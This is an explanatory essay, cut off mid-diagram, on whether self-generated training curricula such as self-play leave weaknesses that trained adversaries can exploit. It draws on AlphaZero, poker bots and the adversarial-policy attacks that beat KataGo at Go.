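# Do self-generated training curricula leave systematic holes that outside adversaries can find?

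## What is a self-generated curriculum, and what counts as a hole in it?

Most machine-learning systems learn from examples that people have collected, such as labelled photographs, records of expert games or pages of text. Some systems make their own examples. A chess program plays both sides of the board and learns from the result, or a language model writes a programming puzzle and then practises on it. A self-generated curriculum is training experience whose content the learner or its copies decide. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that IBM researchers developed in 1992, improved by playing versions of itself. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the company's account of its program for the video game StarCraft II, cites it as an early case.

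With a self-generated curriculum, nobody has to supply the examples, and they get harder as the learner improves. But the learner practises only on what its own play or writing produces. A hole is a class of situations that the learner handles badly, that its own training rarely or never produces, and that someone else can bring about. A chess program that would blunder in a position no legal game can reach has no hole there, because no opponent can bring that position about.

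### Four sources of experience

In self-play, a program trains by playing against its current version or earlier versions of itself. The standard example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's training as a loop.

A neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$ takes in a position and puts out two things: a probability for each move, $p$, and an estimate $v$ of how the game will end. The program does not play straight from $p$. It first runs a tree search, trying out many continuations in memory and preferring moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good estimates so far, and that the search has seldom tried. (The number of positions a Go program examines in this way before each move is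 its search visits.) The program then turns the count of how often it tried each move into a second set of probabilities, $\pi$, and picks its move from those. It does the same for the other side, with the same network. When the game ends, the rules give an outcome $z$: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training then adjusts $\theta$ to make this quantity smaller:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

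The first term penalises errors in predicting the game's result. The second pulls the network's raw move probabilities towards those the search produced, and the third keeps the parameters from growing too large. The adjusted network then plays the next games, and the process repeats.

AlphaZero began with random parameters, so it played randomly at first, and it trained for 700,000 steps on each of the games it learned. Its training data came from its own move choices, apart from some random noise that gave neglected moves a chance of being played. Silver and colleagues published a partial record of these choices, plotting the share of self-play games in which AlphaZero used each of the twelve openings most popular with human chess players over the course of training. When an opening's share falls to zero, AlphaZero is no longer training on games that use it.

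Programs differ in which version of themselves they play. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, use "vanilla" self-play for training against the latest version only, and "fictitious" self-play for drawing opponents evenly from all earlier versions. The choice matters in games with non-transitivity, where A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. A learner that only ever faces its latest self can then go round in circles, from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. (Proofs that some of these methods approach perfect play exist, under conditions that large games strain.)

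Population-based training raises many agents together and replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, named its two steps "exploit", in which a lagging member copies the weights and settings of a better one, and "explore", in which it randomly alters the copied settings. "Exploit" here means copying, not exploiting an opponent. The method began as a way to tune networks, but members of a population can also supply one another with training experience. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents to play the video game Quake III Arena Capture the Flag. The agents served as one another's teammates and opponents, usually matched with players of similar skill. A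 random generator drew the maps, so the population generated the other players in this curriculum but not the terrain.

A league is a population of current and past agents in which some, called exploiters, train only to beat particular other members and so expose their weaknesses. The best-known league produced AlphaStar. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that its main agents spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on past league members, facing the hardest of these most often. The remaining 15% were against old exploiters and past players that the agent could no longer beat. AlphaStar's agents all started by imitating human games from a collection of 971,000 replays, so their curriculum was only partly self-generated.

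Language models can write their own exercises. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model plays two roles, a proposer that writes problems and a solver that trains on them. The proposer might write a short program and an input. A Python interpreter runs the program to check that it works and to get the correct output, which the solver has to predict. In the other two task types, the solver works out a possible input or the program itself. Both roles learn from rewards. The solver gets 1 for a right answer. The proposer gets $1-\bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the solver's average success rate over several attempts, except that it gets nothing for a problem the solver always gets right or always gets wrong.

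A problem solved once in eight tries earns the proposer a reward of 0.875, one solved seven times in eight earns 0.125, and one never solved earns 0. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the reward is highest for problems the solver can only just solve. Because unsolved problems earn nothing, the proposer has no incentive to write any kind of problem that the solver always fails.

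The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another variant, a coding model that alternates between planting bugs and fixing them. When no interpreter can check the answer, the solver's most common answer may have to serve as the answer key. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses this method and warns that training on unreliable keys can reinforce mistakes from one round to the next. The paper also describes systems that let in outside material, such as a collection of documents or a few human-written examples. R-Zero, one of the systems it uses for comparison, penalises its question-writer for repetition. This is a simple diversity method, a training rule that rewards agents or tasks for differing from those already present.

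Exercises of this kind are a form of synthetic data, which is any training text or examples written by a model. Repeatedly training on model output risks model collapse, in which the output first loses rare content and later declines in quality.

### States, policies and exploitability

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In Go, it consists of the stones on the board and whose turn it is. Poker players see only part of the state, so theorists group together the states a player can't tell apart. A policy, or strategy, is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. A visitation distribution describes how often each state occurs when a given set of players plays.

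The visitation distribution depends on all the players, so a learner with a fixed policy meets different states when its opponent changes. Self-play trains the learner on the distribution it produces with its copies, and an outsider with different habits produces a different one. A hole is a region of states that self-play almost never reaches, that some outsider can make the learner reach often, and in which the learner plays badly. Studies of language models often measure only the first of these conditions, by showing that the model's exercises or texts lack variety. That is a reason to suspect a hole, but it doesn't show that the model fails on what is missing or that anyone can exploit the failure.

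For games there is an exact measure of what an outsider could win. Call the fixed system under attack the victim, and a player trained or coached specifically to beat it the adversary. The adversary's ideal is the best response, the strategy that scores highest against this one fixed opponent. Take a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Write $v(\pi,\mu)$ for the average result of policy $\pi$ against policy $\mu$, $b(\pi)$ for the best response to $\pi$, and $v^*$ for the value of the game, the result that perfect play guarantees against anyone. (In this notation $\pi$ is a whole policy, not the search probabilities of AlphaZero.) Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define the victim's shortfall as

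$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi))$$

and exploitability as the average of this shortfall over the two seats at the table. In a symmetric game the seats are alike and exploitability is simply $\delta$. In words, it is how much more a best response wins against a strategy than it could win against perfect play.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player can be exploitable without having a hole. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Perfect play is to choose each move a third of the time, and the value of the game is 0. Suppose a player instead chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against an opponent who always plays paper, the player loses with rock (½ × −1), draws with paper and wins with scissors (¼ × 1), for an average of −0.25 per round. An opponent who always plays rock only breaks even, and one who always plays scissors loses 0.25 per round. Always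 playing paper is therefore a best response, and the player's exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25. The player still has no hole, because the game has only one situation and the player meets it every round. Exploitability measures every weakness, whether or not it comes from missing experience.

Computing an exact best response requires going through the whole game tree, which is barely feasible for the limit version of two-player Texas hold'em poker, with about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points, and infeasible for Go, with about 10<sup>170</sup>. In large games, researchers can train an adversary instead. Once the victim's policy is fixed, the victim becomes part of the environment, and finding a good response is an ordinary one-player learning problem. Whatever the adversary wins is a lower bound on what a best response would win, so a successful attack proves that the victim has a weakness,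 but a failed attack is little evidence that it has none. When Timbers and colleagues attacked their own chess program at different stages of its training, the adversary beat an early version and failed against later ones. They attributed the failure to the adversary never happening to win a first game it could learn from.

In games like chess and Go, a strong program with one losing line and a program that always resigns both count formally as maximally exploitable. For such games, Timbers and colleagues suggest looking at how much training the adversary needs to beat the program.

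### Why a high rating does not settle the matter

People usually judge a program's strength by its record against other players, often summarized as an Elo rating, which is calculated from wins, draws and losses. AlphaZero, for example, lost none of its 100 match games against the chess program Stockfish. But such a record averages results over the opponents a program has actually faced, so it doesn't measure exploitability, which is how badly the program would do against the possible opponent best able to beat it.

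The two measures can rank players in opposite orders. The rock-heavy player from above gains 0.25 per round against a field of opponents who always choose scissors, while the perfect player gains nothing and ranks lower. Perfect play is also bad at revealing faults in others, since it only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured how much poker programs from an annual competition could lose to a simple adversary built to exploit them. In the competition, fewer than 24 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand separated the top three programs in their matches with each other. The adversary knew each program's strategy, used its bets to work out which cards it probably held, and looked one action ahead. It won more than 3,180 thousandths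 per hand against every program they could obtain, while folding every hand loses only 750. The least exploitable program tested, Act1, had lost in the competition to Slumbot, which was also tested. These programs worked from solutions to simplified versions of poker, and much of their weakness came from treating similar hands as identical, so the result is weak evidence about self-generated curricula. It does show that a program can rate well against other programs and still be highly exploitable.

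Some developers have acknowledged this limit. AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players in anonymous online games, but Vinyals and colleagues note that these conditions "do not directly measure" how exploitable it would be under repeated play. The Capture the Flag team tested repeated play by having two professional games testers practise for twelve hours against one fixed pair of agents. By the end, the testers won 25% of games. This suggests the agents were hard for two people to exploit in twelve hours, but a trained adversary can play far more games, and amateurs have since beaten top Go programs with a plan that such an adversary found.

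### Never seen, misjudged or forgotten

A successful attack shows that the victim plays badly in at least one situation, but not why. People often confuse three possible explanations.

The victim may never have encountered the situation in training. To show this, someone has to describe the situation precisely enough for a computer to count it, and then find almost no cases in the training games at any stage. A low count is not enough without evidence of bad play, because networks generalise, and a good Go program plays well in many positions it has never seen.

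Or the victim may have visited the situation often, including late in training, and still misjudge it, so that the network's forecasts for those positions keep disagreeing with the results. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) explains how this can happen in KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by much the same loop as AlphaZero. Every move of a game provides training data for choosing moves, but the whole game provides only one win or loss for learning to forecast results. If the program loses because the opponent captured stones it had evaluated as safe, the result alone doesn't show what went wrong. Wu therefore also trained the network to predict who would own each point of the board at the end. This changes what the network learns from each game without changing which games the program plays. If such a change fixes a fault, missing experience was probably not the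 cause.

The third possibility is that the victim learned the skill and then forgot it. In that case, an early snapshot of the program handles the situation, a later one does not, and the count drops in between. Vinyals and colleagues measured forgetting in AlphaStar by an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions. Agents trained with plain self-play reached a high rating but forgot more.

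Timbers and colleagues' attack on a Go program they had trained themselves shows how hard it can be to tell these three faults apart. The adversary kept playing until the board was almost full, and then both sides passed, which ends the game. The victim had predicted a certain win until the end, but it lost because the computer's scoring left dead stones on the board. Human players would have removed them and given the victim the game. The wrong forecast looks like misjudgement, but the researchers' best guess is that the program had seen such boards only at the very start of self-play, when its moves were nearly random, and had since forgotten that they lose. Retraining the victim on the losing positions would not settle the question, since extra practice could help with any of the three faults. Counting such boards across all the training games, and trying the same attack on early snapshots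 of the program, would come much closer to settling it.

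## Why can self-play miss situations that an opponent can force?

There is a good argument that self-play shouldn't leave holes at all. A program in training plays against a copy of itself, which is rewarded for winning and varies its moves from game to game. If the program has a weakness, the copy should eventually find it and use it to win. The program then loses those games, and training corrects the fault. If this argument is right, the easier a weakness is to exploit, the sooner it disappears, and only weaknesses that are very hard to exploit would be left for an adversary to find. Mathematicians have proved something close to this for one idealised kind of self-play.

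### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which Brown published in 1951 as a way to solve games by computer, two players play the same game repeatedly. In each round, each player counts how often the opponent has used each move so far, then plays the best response to that mixture.

Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players both open with rock, then always play the best response to the record of past moves, keeping their current move when two are equally good. Paper beats rock, so both switch to paper and play it three times. Scissors does best against the resulting record of one rock and three papers, so they play scissors six times, then rock nine times, then paper twelve times, and so on. The players never settle on a move, but the mixture of all their past moves evens out. Its exploitability is 0.3 points per round after 10 rounds, 0.13 after 46 and 0.08 after 109.

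In the same year, Julia Robinson proved that with this method, the players' mixtures approach a Nash equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, and in a zero-sum game each of those strategies has zero exploitability. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) extended the method to games with many moves and hidden information. One version computes best responses by going through the whole game tree. In the other, each player learns from sampled games, training one model to beat the opponent's average past play and another to imitate its own average play. In small poker games, both versions came close to equilibrium.

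There are also proofs for methods closer to current practice. Policy-gradient learning adjusts a network so that actions that led to good results become more likely. According to work that *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites, it gets close to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games if the training objective includes a regularisation term, such as a small reward for randomness. The time it needs is polynomial in the number of states, which is a strong guarantee for small games but of little practical help for Go, where the number of states is enormous.

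### Where practice departs from the proofs

Robinson's guarantee covers the average of all past play, but many developers keep only the latest network. In the rock-paper-scissors example, both players choose scissors in every round from 86 to 109, so anyone who noticed could win all of those rounds with rock. In Go and chess, perfect play doesn't require mixing moves, so a single network could in principle be unexploitable, but the proof doesn't show that the latest network ever reaches that point.

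The guarantee also puts no useful limit on how long convergence takes. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the remaining gap to equilibrium shrinks in proportion to $t^{-1/2}$ after $t$ rounds, so that four times as many rounds would halve it. A counterexample appeared in 2025, and Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) then proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that no rate of this kind holds for all games. For every whole number $k \ge 2$, they construct a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ moves per player in which the gap shrinks as $t^{-1/k}$. Halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds with 20 moves ($k=4$) and 256 times as many with 76 moves ($k=8$). They designed these games to converge slowly, and I know of no proof that Go or StarCraft II behaves like them, so the result mainly removes a general assurance about speed rather than predicting that self-play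 will fail in those games.

The zero-sum condition matters too. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes a non-zero-sum variation on rock-paper-scissors, found by Lloyd Shapley in 1964, in which fictitious play never reaches equilibrium. Absolute Zero, in which one language model both proposes and solves problems, isn't zero-sum either, because the proposer and solver both earn nothing from a problem that the solver never solves.

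Self-play can also miss situations when its best responses are not good enough. The version of fictitious play that Heinrich and colleagues build on allows approximate best responses only if their shortfall shrinks to zero over time. Training a network by trial and error for a limited period does not guarantee this. Timbers and colleagues trained agents with A2C, a standard trial-and-error method, for 100,000 games each of Leduc poker (a tiny version of poker) and the bluffing game Liar's Dice. In both games, the trained agent was slightly more exploitable than a player who picks moves at random. In Leduc, a best response gained 4.78 against the agent, summed over the two seats, and 4.74 against the random player.

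Self-play from sampled games trains the network only on positions that come up. If play never reaches a position, the strategy there can be anything without changing either player's results. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in games small enough to measure exactly. They made the decisions in two simple card games harder to carry out. To bet, for example, an agent had to walk across a grid to the betting square. The strategy of the card game stayed the same, but an untrained agent now rarely reached the interesting positions. With a fixed computing budget, agents in the harder versions were less exploitable when some of their training games started from intermediate positions in an outside dataset.

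This comes close to isolating the cause, because only the starting positions differed and the learning rule stayed the same. The dataset was synthetic, though, and the method has a drawback in games with hidden information. A poker player infers an opponent's cards from the earlier betting, and starting a game mid-hand can distort those inferences. Lanier and colleagues reduced the distortion by giving the network information about which games had started normally.

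### Going round in circles

Self-play makes steady progress if beating the latest version also means beating all the earlier ones. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) show in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that this condition can fail badly. They prove that any symmetric zero-sum game between trained agents splits into a transitive part, where the difference between two agents' ratings decides the result, and a cyclic part, where each agent's wins against some opponents are balanced by losses to others.

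Their simplest cyclic example is the disc game. Each agent is a point in a disc, here of radius 1, and agent $v=(v_1,v_2)$ scores $v_1w_2-v_2w_1$ against agent $w=(w_1,w_2)$. If self-play starts at $(1,0)$, the best response is $(0,-1)$, which scores 1. The next best responses are $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$, and then $(1,0)$ again. Each version beats the one before it by the widest possible margin, yet the fourth loses to the first.

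A learner that cycles like this has met the situations it now handles badly, but has forgotten them. Keeping old versions as opponents is a sensible remedy, but it only covers strategies that some version once used. As Balduzzi and colleagues point out, an agent that looks useless may belong to a cycle that nobody has seen in full. Someone who had only ever seen rock and paper would conclude that rock was useless, because they wouldn't know that it beats scissors. If no version of a Go program has ever tried a certain plan, practising against its past versions won't prepare it for that plan.

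Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height stands for overall strength, and width for the number of strategies at that strength that beat one another in cycles. There are few such strategies at the top, very many in the middle, and few again at the bottom, where players are trying to lose.

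Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the wide middle exists. In Go, each player can use its early moves to fill its own half of the board in an order that encodes an identifying number. Both players then look up which number is supposed to win, and the designated loser resigns. This can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. These strategies are very weak but stronger than those that try to lose, so the researchers place them in the middle.

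The claim that the top is narrow is based on samples of about 1,000 agents from each of several games. The agents were standard search programs with different search depths and random seeds, along with some that tried to lose. The researchers sorted them into clusters. The top cluster holds the agents that appear in an equilibrium mixture of the whole sample, the next holds those in an equilibrium of the remaining agents, and so on. The clusters were largest at middling strength and small near the top. In simulated training on these samples, small populations cycled through the same strategies, while populations above a critical size usually reached the strongest ones.

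If the hypothesis holds, a program that is already strong needs only a few different training opponents to keep improving. That would help explain why fairly plain self-play has worked so well in Go and chess. A strong program may still lose to a deliberately odd opponent, because the ordering applies to whole clusters, and a single member of a high cluster can lose to a member of a lower one. Suppose A, B and C beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and D beats A but loses to B and C. D belongs to a lower cluster because an even mixture of A, B and C beats it on average. But if the deployed program is A, D wins every game.

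The sample also included no agents trained to beat a particular victim, and its Go agents played on a 3×3 board. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that cycles may trouble learning algorithms more than they trouble people, because an algorithm told to beat certain opponents may find a strategy that does so but is otherwise weak. They cite the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program that plays Dota 2.

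### How a rare mistake becomes a common one

A hypothetical example shows how little a hole can affect results in training. Suppose a certain type of position arises in 1 of every 10,000 self-play games, and the program loses 90% of the games in which it has to defend that position. These losses make up 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009 of its games, or 0.009%. Now suppose an adversary finds a way to force the position in 95% of games. The program loses 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of its games against that adversary this way. It plays the position as well as before, but the position occurs 0.95 / 0.0001 = 9,500 times as often. This ratio is the amplification.

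A drop of 0.009 percentage points in the win rate is nearly undetectable, because a test match would need about 31 million games before the standard error fell that low. The training signal for fixing the weakness is also small. Cutting the loss rate in the position from 90% to 50% would gain 0.004 points, so a change to the network that did this but lost 0.005 points in ordinary positions would lower its self-play results overall.

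Self-play can leave this position rare even though the attacking copy wins 90% of the games that reach it. In AlphaZero's training, one network evaluates positions for both sides. If it wrongly rates the position as safe for the defender, it also rates it as bad for the attacker, so the attacking copy avoids a position it would win. With a correct rating, the attacking copy should learn to aim for the position, which would then become common enough for the program to learn the defence. Under the wrong rating, the rare games that reach the position provide some correction, since training compares the forecast with the result, but 1 game in 10,000 provides little. An adversary with its own network, trained on its results against this victim, doesn't start with the same error.

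Reinforcement-learning theorists use much the same ratio. A concentrability coefficient measures how much more often a situation can occur in the play that matters than in the data the learner had. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, study a learner that has to find an equilibrium from a fixed set of recorded games. Their version of the coefficient, $C^*$, is the largest value of

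$$\frac{d^{\mu^*,\nu}(s,a,b)}{d^{\rho}(s,a,b)}$$

and of the same ratio with the players' roles reversed. Here $d$ is the probability that state $s$ occurs at a given step and the players choose actions $a$ and $b$. The denominator refers to the recorded games. In the numerator, one player follows an equilibrium strategy $\mu^*$ and the other follows any strategy $\nu$ whatsoever, including a very odd one.

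The bound on the algorithm's remaining error grows with $\sqrt{C^*/n}$, where $n$ is the number of recorded games. If an adversary could force the position from the example on a perfect player just as often, $C^*$ would be at least 9,500. The algorithm would then need at least 9,500 times as many games to get the same guarantee as with $C^* = 1$.

A learner with no opponent needs only data that cover the best policy. Cui and Du prove that when there is an opponent, records of perfect play by both sides aren't enough. Their proof uses two tiny games whose payoff tables differ in a single entry. The first player picks a row and wants a high number, and the second picks a column and wants a low one.

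| | Second player picks $b_1$ | Second player picks $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| **First player picks $a_1$** | 0.25 in both games | 0.5 in both games |
| **First player picks $a_2$** | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 in both games |

Perfect play is $a_1$ against $b_1$ in game 1 and $a_2$ against $b_2$ in game 2. Suppose the records cover every combination except $a_2$ against $b_1$. They then include perfect play for both games, but however much of this data the learner has, it can't tell which game it is playing, so it can't know what to play. The missing entry matters because it is what a player would get by departing from perfect play, and an equilibrium is defined as play in which no player gains by such a departure.

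These theorems describe worst cases. They assume fixed data and a separate estimate for every situation, whereas self-play keeps collecting games and a neural network generalizes from one position to similar ones. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) also shows that in some games the data need to cover far fewer departures. The 9,500 multiplier applies to the theoretical guarantee, so a real program might need much less extra practice.

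### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Poker researchers have a form of self-play that deals with neglected situations directly. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, pits a strategy against itself. In its basic form, it goes through every decision point in the game on every pass, including those that the current strategy would never reach. At each one, it computes how much better each action would have done than the current mixture of actions. For player $i$, decision point $I$ and action $a$, one pass adds the regret

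$$r(I,a)=\sum_{h\in I}\pi_{-i}(h)\,\big[u_i(h,a)-u_i(h)\big]$$

The sum runs over the states $h$ that the player can't tell apart. $u_i(h)$ is the player's expected winnings from $h$ under the current strategies, and $u_i(h,a)$ is the expected winnings if the player first takes action $a$. On the next pass, the player chooses actions in proportion to each action's accumulated regret, ignoring negative totals.

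The weight $\pi_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to $h$, leaving out the player's own choices. Suppose a player makes a certain odd bet once in 10,000 hands, and the opponent raises in reply half the time. In sampled self-play, the player practises the position after the raise once in 20,000 hands. CFR gives that position a weight of one half, as if the player always made the bet.

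Ordinary self-play lacks this. If the odd bet would beat the opponent's current replies, the player's regret for not making it rises on every pass, however rarely the player makes it. The player also learns how to follow up the bet before making it often. Once the player does bet this way often, the position carries more weight for the defender too, who then learns the right reply. In Leduc poker, where the A2C agent was more exploitable than random play, Timbers and colleagues report an exploitability of about 0.00001 after 1,000 passes of CFR+, a faster variant.

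The drawback is that visiting every decision point takes a lot of computation. Lisý and Bowling note that the near-complete solution of limit hold'em took more than 900 processor-years and 11 terabytes of storage. No-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets, is far larger and can have more than 10<sup>160</sup> decision points. Developers therefore ran counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) on a simplified game that grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes, and CFR's guarantee held only within that game. When a real opponent bet some other amount, the program treated it as one of the allowed sizes.

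To measure what this costs, Lisý and Bowling devised local best response, the simple adversary that beat every competition program they could obtain. It begins by treating every pair of cards the program might hold as equally likely. After each action by the program, it looks up how often the program would take that action with each pair and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. On its own turn, it works out its chance $w$ of winning if both players merely check or call from then on. With a pot of $P$ and nothing to call, checking is worth $wP$. Betting $x$ is worth

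$$fP+(1-f)\big[w'(P+x)-(1-w')x\big]$$

where $f$ is the probability that the program folds and $w'$ is the adversary's chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. Say the pot is 10 and $w$ is 0.5, so checking is worth 5. If a bet of 10 makes the program fold 40% of the time, and $w'$ is 0.45, betting is worth 4 + 0.6 × (9 − 5.5) = 6.1, and local best response bets.

Their clearest evidence of a hole comes from a program that distinguished every hand exactly but knew only four options: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. It was nearly unexploitable by an opponent with the same four options, against which an exact best response won only 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand. With 56 bet sizes available in the last two rounds of betting, local best response won 2,403. It still won 1,849 with only a handful of unfamiliar sizes, and a randomised way of matching unfamiliar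 bets to familiar ones reduced the 2,403 only to 1,981. The program never met these bets in training and answered them badly, and any opponent with enough chips could make them.

Lumping hands together hurt two older competition programs, both named Hyperborean, more than missing bets did. This is a fault in how the programs represented situations they had practised. Both lost more than 4,700 thousandths per hand to bet sizes from their own training. Adding unfamiliar sizes raised the loss to 5,062 for one and didn't raise it for the other. Local best response also misses weaknesses. When restricted to the four familiar options, it lost 536 thousandths per hand to the program that distinguished every hand, although a true best response would have won.

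In competitive Pokémon battles, the method used to choose moves can matter a lot, even with the same trained agent. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) reports that when the agent used CFR, a best response within the part of the game it had searched gained only 0.0004 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the agent used a search that set move probabilities by how often it had tried each move, it remained competitive against a fixed set of opponents, but a local best response exploited it in every mode of play.

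## How did weak players come to beat the strongest Go programs?

The method that beat the best Go programs began with simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries against robot players that another team had trained by self-play in a physics simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, for example, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. These victims had practised against random older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, and received a reward only for the final result. An adversary had no access to the inside of the victim's network, and it could change what the victim saw only by moving its own body.

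The adversary stopped the runner in 86% of games, compared with 47% for the runner's normal opponent. It did this without standing up or touching the runner. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over. Gleave and colleagues then blinded the runner by replacing its view of the blocker with a fixed, ordinary position. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary, but the normal blocker's win rate against it rose to 78%. The adversary's posture was evidently causing the runner's network to produce bad movements.

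Most victims could handle an unfamiliar opponent unless it had been trained to behave in the way that hurt them most. Opponents that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in a sumo contest, though they won 30% to 50% in a penalty shootout.

One objection is that these victims weren't very good. A simulated humanoid has trouble staying upright, so a small disturbance can decide the game. The attack was also less reliable when the adversary had to keep its own balance. A sumo player loses if it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. AIhub's *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) calls this "surprisingly effective". One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the adversary. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents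 did. It was reasonable to expect that a player far above human level would not have faults like these in a game that doesn't involve balance.

### Training an adversary for KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested that expectation on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19×19 grid. Stones never move. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points directly next to it are its liberties. When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy group, the whole group comes off the board. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

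The adversary had to win by placing stones and passing, like any other player. It could run a frozen copy of KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has at least this much access.

KataGo learns from both sides of its games against itself. The adversary played against KataGo and trained only on its own turns, since training on KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate the victim. It also searched differently. An ordinary Go program's search assumes that the opponent will choose moves the program itself rates highly, so the program avoids setting a trap if it can see the way out. The adversary's search treats the two players separately. On its own turns, it explores the move $c$ with the highest value of

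$$\bar v(c)+\alpha\,p(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{1+n(c)}$$

Here $\bar v(c)$ is the average forecast of the positions examined after $c$, $p(c)$ is the probability that the adversary's network gives the move, $n$ is the total number of positions examined so far, $n(c)$ is the number examined after $c$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the search explores. On the victim's turns, the search draws a move from the probabilities that KataGo's own network outputs, so a trap that KataGo would fall into also works in the search.

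This method models KataGo as if it played without search, so it underestimates KataGo when it does search. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that runs KataGo's full search on each of KataGo's simulated turns. That version is more accurate, but it multiplies the computation by the number of visits in KataGo's search.

The adversary's network started out random, and a random player almost never beats KataGo, so it trained on a curriculum. KataGo's developers had published versions from throughout its training, so the adversary could start against an old version and move to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. It could also learn from games it lost, because it trained on the same extra predictions as KataGo, such as which player would own each point at the end of the game.

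An adversary trained this way might have become better at Go than KataGo. To rule that out, Wang and colleagues tracked how much compute its training used and checked whether ordinary players could beat it.

### The pass attack

The first adversary was trained for 20.4 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for one day), which is 0.13% of the 15,881 or more used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search. Without search, KataGo is about as strong as one of Europe's top 100 players.

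The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner of the board and left scattered stones in the large area that KataGo dominated. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under the computer rules used, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones, so the scattered stones kept most of KataGo's territory from counting. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After placing its last stone, KataGo forecast a win by 134.5 points on average, although it was one move away from losing by 86.

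The adversary's forecasts near the end were off by about 2 points, while KataGo's were off by more than 200. The adversary's network was trained separately and didn't make KataGo's mistake. A copy of KataGo, which is the opponent it faces in self-play, would have made the same mistake.

Human players would have removed the scattered stones as dead, so some people suggested that KataGo passed because it was following human custom. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's settings for human-style play, and that it had trained on these rules at least as often as on any others. I think that answers the objection about the rules. However, when KataGo used just 8 search visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15% (88% when the adversary used a search that took more computation), and at 32 visits the attack no longer worked. KataGo used 250 or 1,500 visits per move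 in the later part of its training. The version that lost was therefore weaker than the one that played those training games, which makes the pass attack fairly weak evidence about self-play.

The researchers then patched KataGo with a hand-written rule that barred it from passing until its only remaining moves were inside territory no opponent could take. The patched program was about as strong as the original, and the pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

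The patch created a new weakness. Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave the area alone. Late in a game, that may require passing, which the patched KataGo wasn't allowed to do. In a separate training run, an adversary that started from an early KataGo network learned to set up these standoffs. It consistently beat the patched program and lost to the original.

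### The cyclic attack

When Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the patched program from a random start, the adversary found a different plan. It first places a small group of stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and its own stones eventually join up into a ring. Meanwhile, the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside. Here is a miniature version, with K for KataGo's stones, A for the adversary's and a dot for an empty point:

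```
.  A  A  A  A  .
A  K  K  K  K  A
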